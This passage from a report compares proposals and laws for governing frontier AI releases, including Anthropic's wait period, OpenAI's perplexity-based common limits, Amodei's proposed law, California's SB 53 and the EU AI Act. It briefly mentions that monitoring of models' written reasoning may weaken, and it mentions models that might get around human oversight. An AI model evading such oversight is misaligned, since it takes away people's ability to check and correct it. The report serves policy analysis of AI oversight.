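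The 14-day wait reduces the temptation to use a new system for research immediately, which is where a "winner takes all" race would begin. It does not delay public release. A company could avoid the wait by releasing many updates, each too small to count as an advance, or by describing capability research as safety research, since some work, such as making a model follow instructions more reliably, can be both. Amodei concedes that 14 days is much less than he wants the law to require, and he presents Anthropic's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

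### Pachocki's common limits

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on a level of ability that none will pass until they can monitor their models better. He proposes to measure it partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over all the tokens, where p is the probability the model gives to each correct token. A lower score means better prediction. A log-perplexity of 0.69 means the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

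The figures in the table come from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The middle column converts them, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Equally likely choices per token | What OpenAI saw or expects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 (a later model) | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
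| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | 2.0 | Further transformative abilities, of unknown kinds |

Pachocki would keep developers from crossing the first limit until they reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the current method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. He expects that method to get worse as models improve. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he has not said where the first limit should be or when it should start.

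The proposal addresses pressure from rivals, because a shared limit would keep the more cautious companies from falling behind. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, write that they make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Perplexity is also a practical trigger, because a developer can watch the score fall during training and stop before it reaches the limit.

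Comparing the scores is harder. Davidmanheim (2026) objects in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, with a log-perplexity of 1.17 per word. If one uses 1.3 tokens per word and the other 1.7, their scores per token are 0.90 and 0.69. The first looks like GPT-4 and the second seems to have reached the limit. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this is not hard, and they are right about this, since developers could measure the score per character instead. But OpenAI calculated its published scores on its own private code, so outsiders can't check them, and a rival's score on different text wouldn't be comparable.

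A more serious weakness is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without improving the score. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all the progress made between the two models.

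Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, adds that a company could deliberately worsen its model's perplexity score without losing any ability it cared about. He would rather limit computing power or delay deployment, partly because companies held at a perplexity limit would keep finding better methods and could advance suddenly once the limit ended. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to manipulate than most alternatives, but agrees that a limit on pretraining alone is not enough.

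### Promises, bargains and laws

The proposals differ most in who decides and what happens to a company that breaks the rule.

| Proposal | Who decides | Cost of breaking it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's stage reviews | OpenAI, with oversight by a board committee | Reputation |
| Embedded evaluators | The company, though evaluators can report what they find | Reputation |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic | Reputation |
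| Amodei's 60 to 90 days | A qualified agency | Legal penalties, not yet specified |
| Pachocki's common limits | Not settled | Not settled |

A company can make a unilateral commitment immediately and without anyone's permission. But the company bears the whole burden and can drop the commitment when that burden grows, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

A company that makes a conditional commitment to wait, provided its rivals also wait, loses little if they refuse. Unlike the competition clauses, which let companies relax their precautions if their rivals do, this arrangement commits them to taking precautions together. Each company has to be able to check on the others, so the common limits would depend on embedded evaluators or something like them. Agreements between competitors may also break competition law. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are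 "legally challenging" and need government support. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI's proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

A law can bind companies that would never agree voluntarily. In his November essay, Amodei sets out five principles for such a law. Developers would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test it, and regulators could block its training, internal use or release. Every frontier company would have embedded evaluators, and the wait of 60 to 90 days would apply to all of them. Finally, regulators would stop models that passed certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei gives no figures for those levels and leaves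 an agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, to set them.

This would relieve pressure from American rivals better than any promise, because a company that waited would know that the others had to wait too. It could fail if the agency lacked the skill to judge the tests, or if officials were as eager to win as the companies. Mowshowitz doubts that required tests and reports will change much unless somebody can act on them. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei writes pages about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down.

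Some also doubt how much Anthropic wants such a law. According to Diario TI, a draft bill from the company, which became known in October, would have overridden state laws, whereas the essay's proposal would leave states free to go further. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, thinks Anthropic's lobbying aims at minimal oversight. Others find the essay too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

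### What the law requires at the end of 2026

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of its catastrophic risks. No official has to approve the model. The highest fine is $1 million per violation, and Anthropic raised $81 billion from its share offering in November, so the fine alone would not deter it. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

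Laws of this kind depend on rules that the companies write for themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, notes that legislation increasingly uses these documents to hold developers to account. A company can make compliance easier by promising less. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a framework for SB 53 that is separate from its own policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for the Californian and European laws, covers the models it has released, but it covers internal use only where a model might get around human oversight.

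The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test and secure them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers don't need approval before a launch, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to make them restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. This is the clearest legal power over launches in the West, but it covers only the European market. China requires companies to complete a security assessment and register many public AI services before offering them, although its rules are mostly about content and don't cover a laboratory's internal use.

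The United States has no federal law written to set launch conditions in advance. Trump ordered reviews of new frontier models, but they are voluntary, ArcaMax reported. The administration had earlier suggested a scheme to prohibit unsafe releases but quickly backed away, according to Liccardo's *AI doesn't need a regulator. It needs a referee* (2026). Congress has considered a bipartisan draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would require safety reports before deployment and audits by organisations that CAISI licenses, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the draft's sponsors introduced its main oversight provisions on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. In Punto Informatico's view, the new Democratic majority improves the chances of a law, but Trump could veto it.

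American officials can stop a model, as the Commerce Department did when it used export controls against Fable 5. LawAI considers the existing powers legally questionable because Congress did not design them for frontier AI and they give the affected company no due process. A developer cannot plan for the use of these powers because it doesn't know in advance what evidence would satisfy the government.

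### Incumbents and foreign rivals

Large companies can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than small ones. Lawfare published an argument that early regulation may therefore protect dominant companies and discourage new ones. Le Pogam similarly fears that the leading laboratories will write the rules and shut everyone else out.

Exempting small companies answers part of this objection. Anthropic's June proposal would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A start-up would face none of these costs until it was large. But a small company could then build a dangerous model without oversight. This will become easier as the computing power needed for a given ability falls, so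 Anthropic would review the limits every year.

The details can still favour the companies that propose them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises an OpenAI proposal for describing in much more detail how federal law would override state law than how danger would be measured or who would assess it. If Congress passed the override and left the rest for later, the companies would be free of state rules before the federal ones worked.

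National laws also leave foreign developers free to continue. Amodei puts the American lead over China at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. If Chinese companies kept advancing at their own pace, each 90-day wait could shorten that lead by about three months, so waiting before each launch would use it up in two to four generations of models. The real loss would probably be smaller, because Chinese companies advance partly by copying American models. Amodei would also tighten controls on chip exports and limit Chinese access to foreign data centres. A law could shorten the wait whenever the lead became too small, but that would bring back the exception for competition and give companies a reason to exaggerate how close China was.
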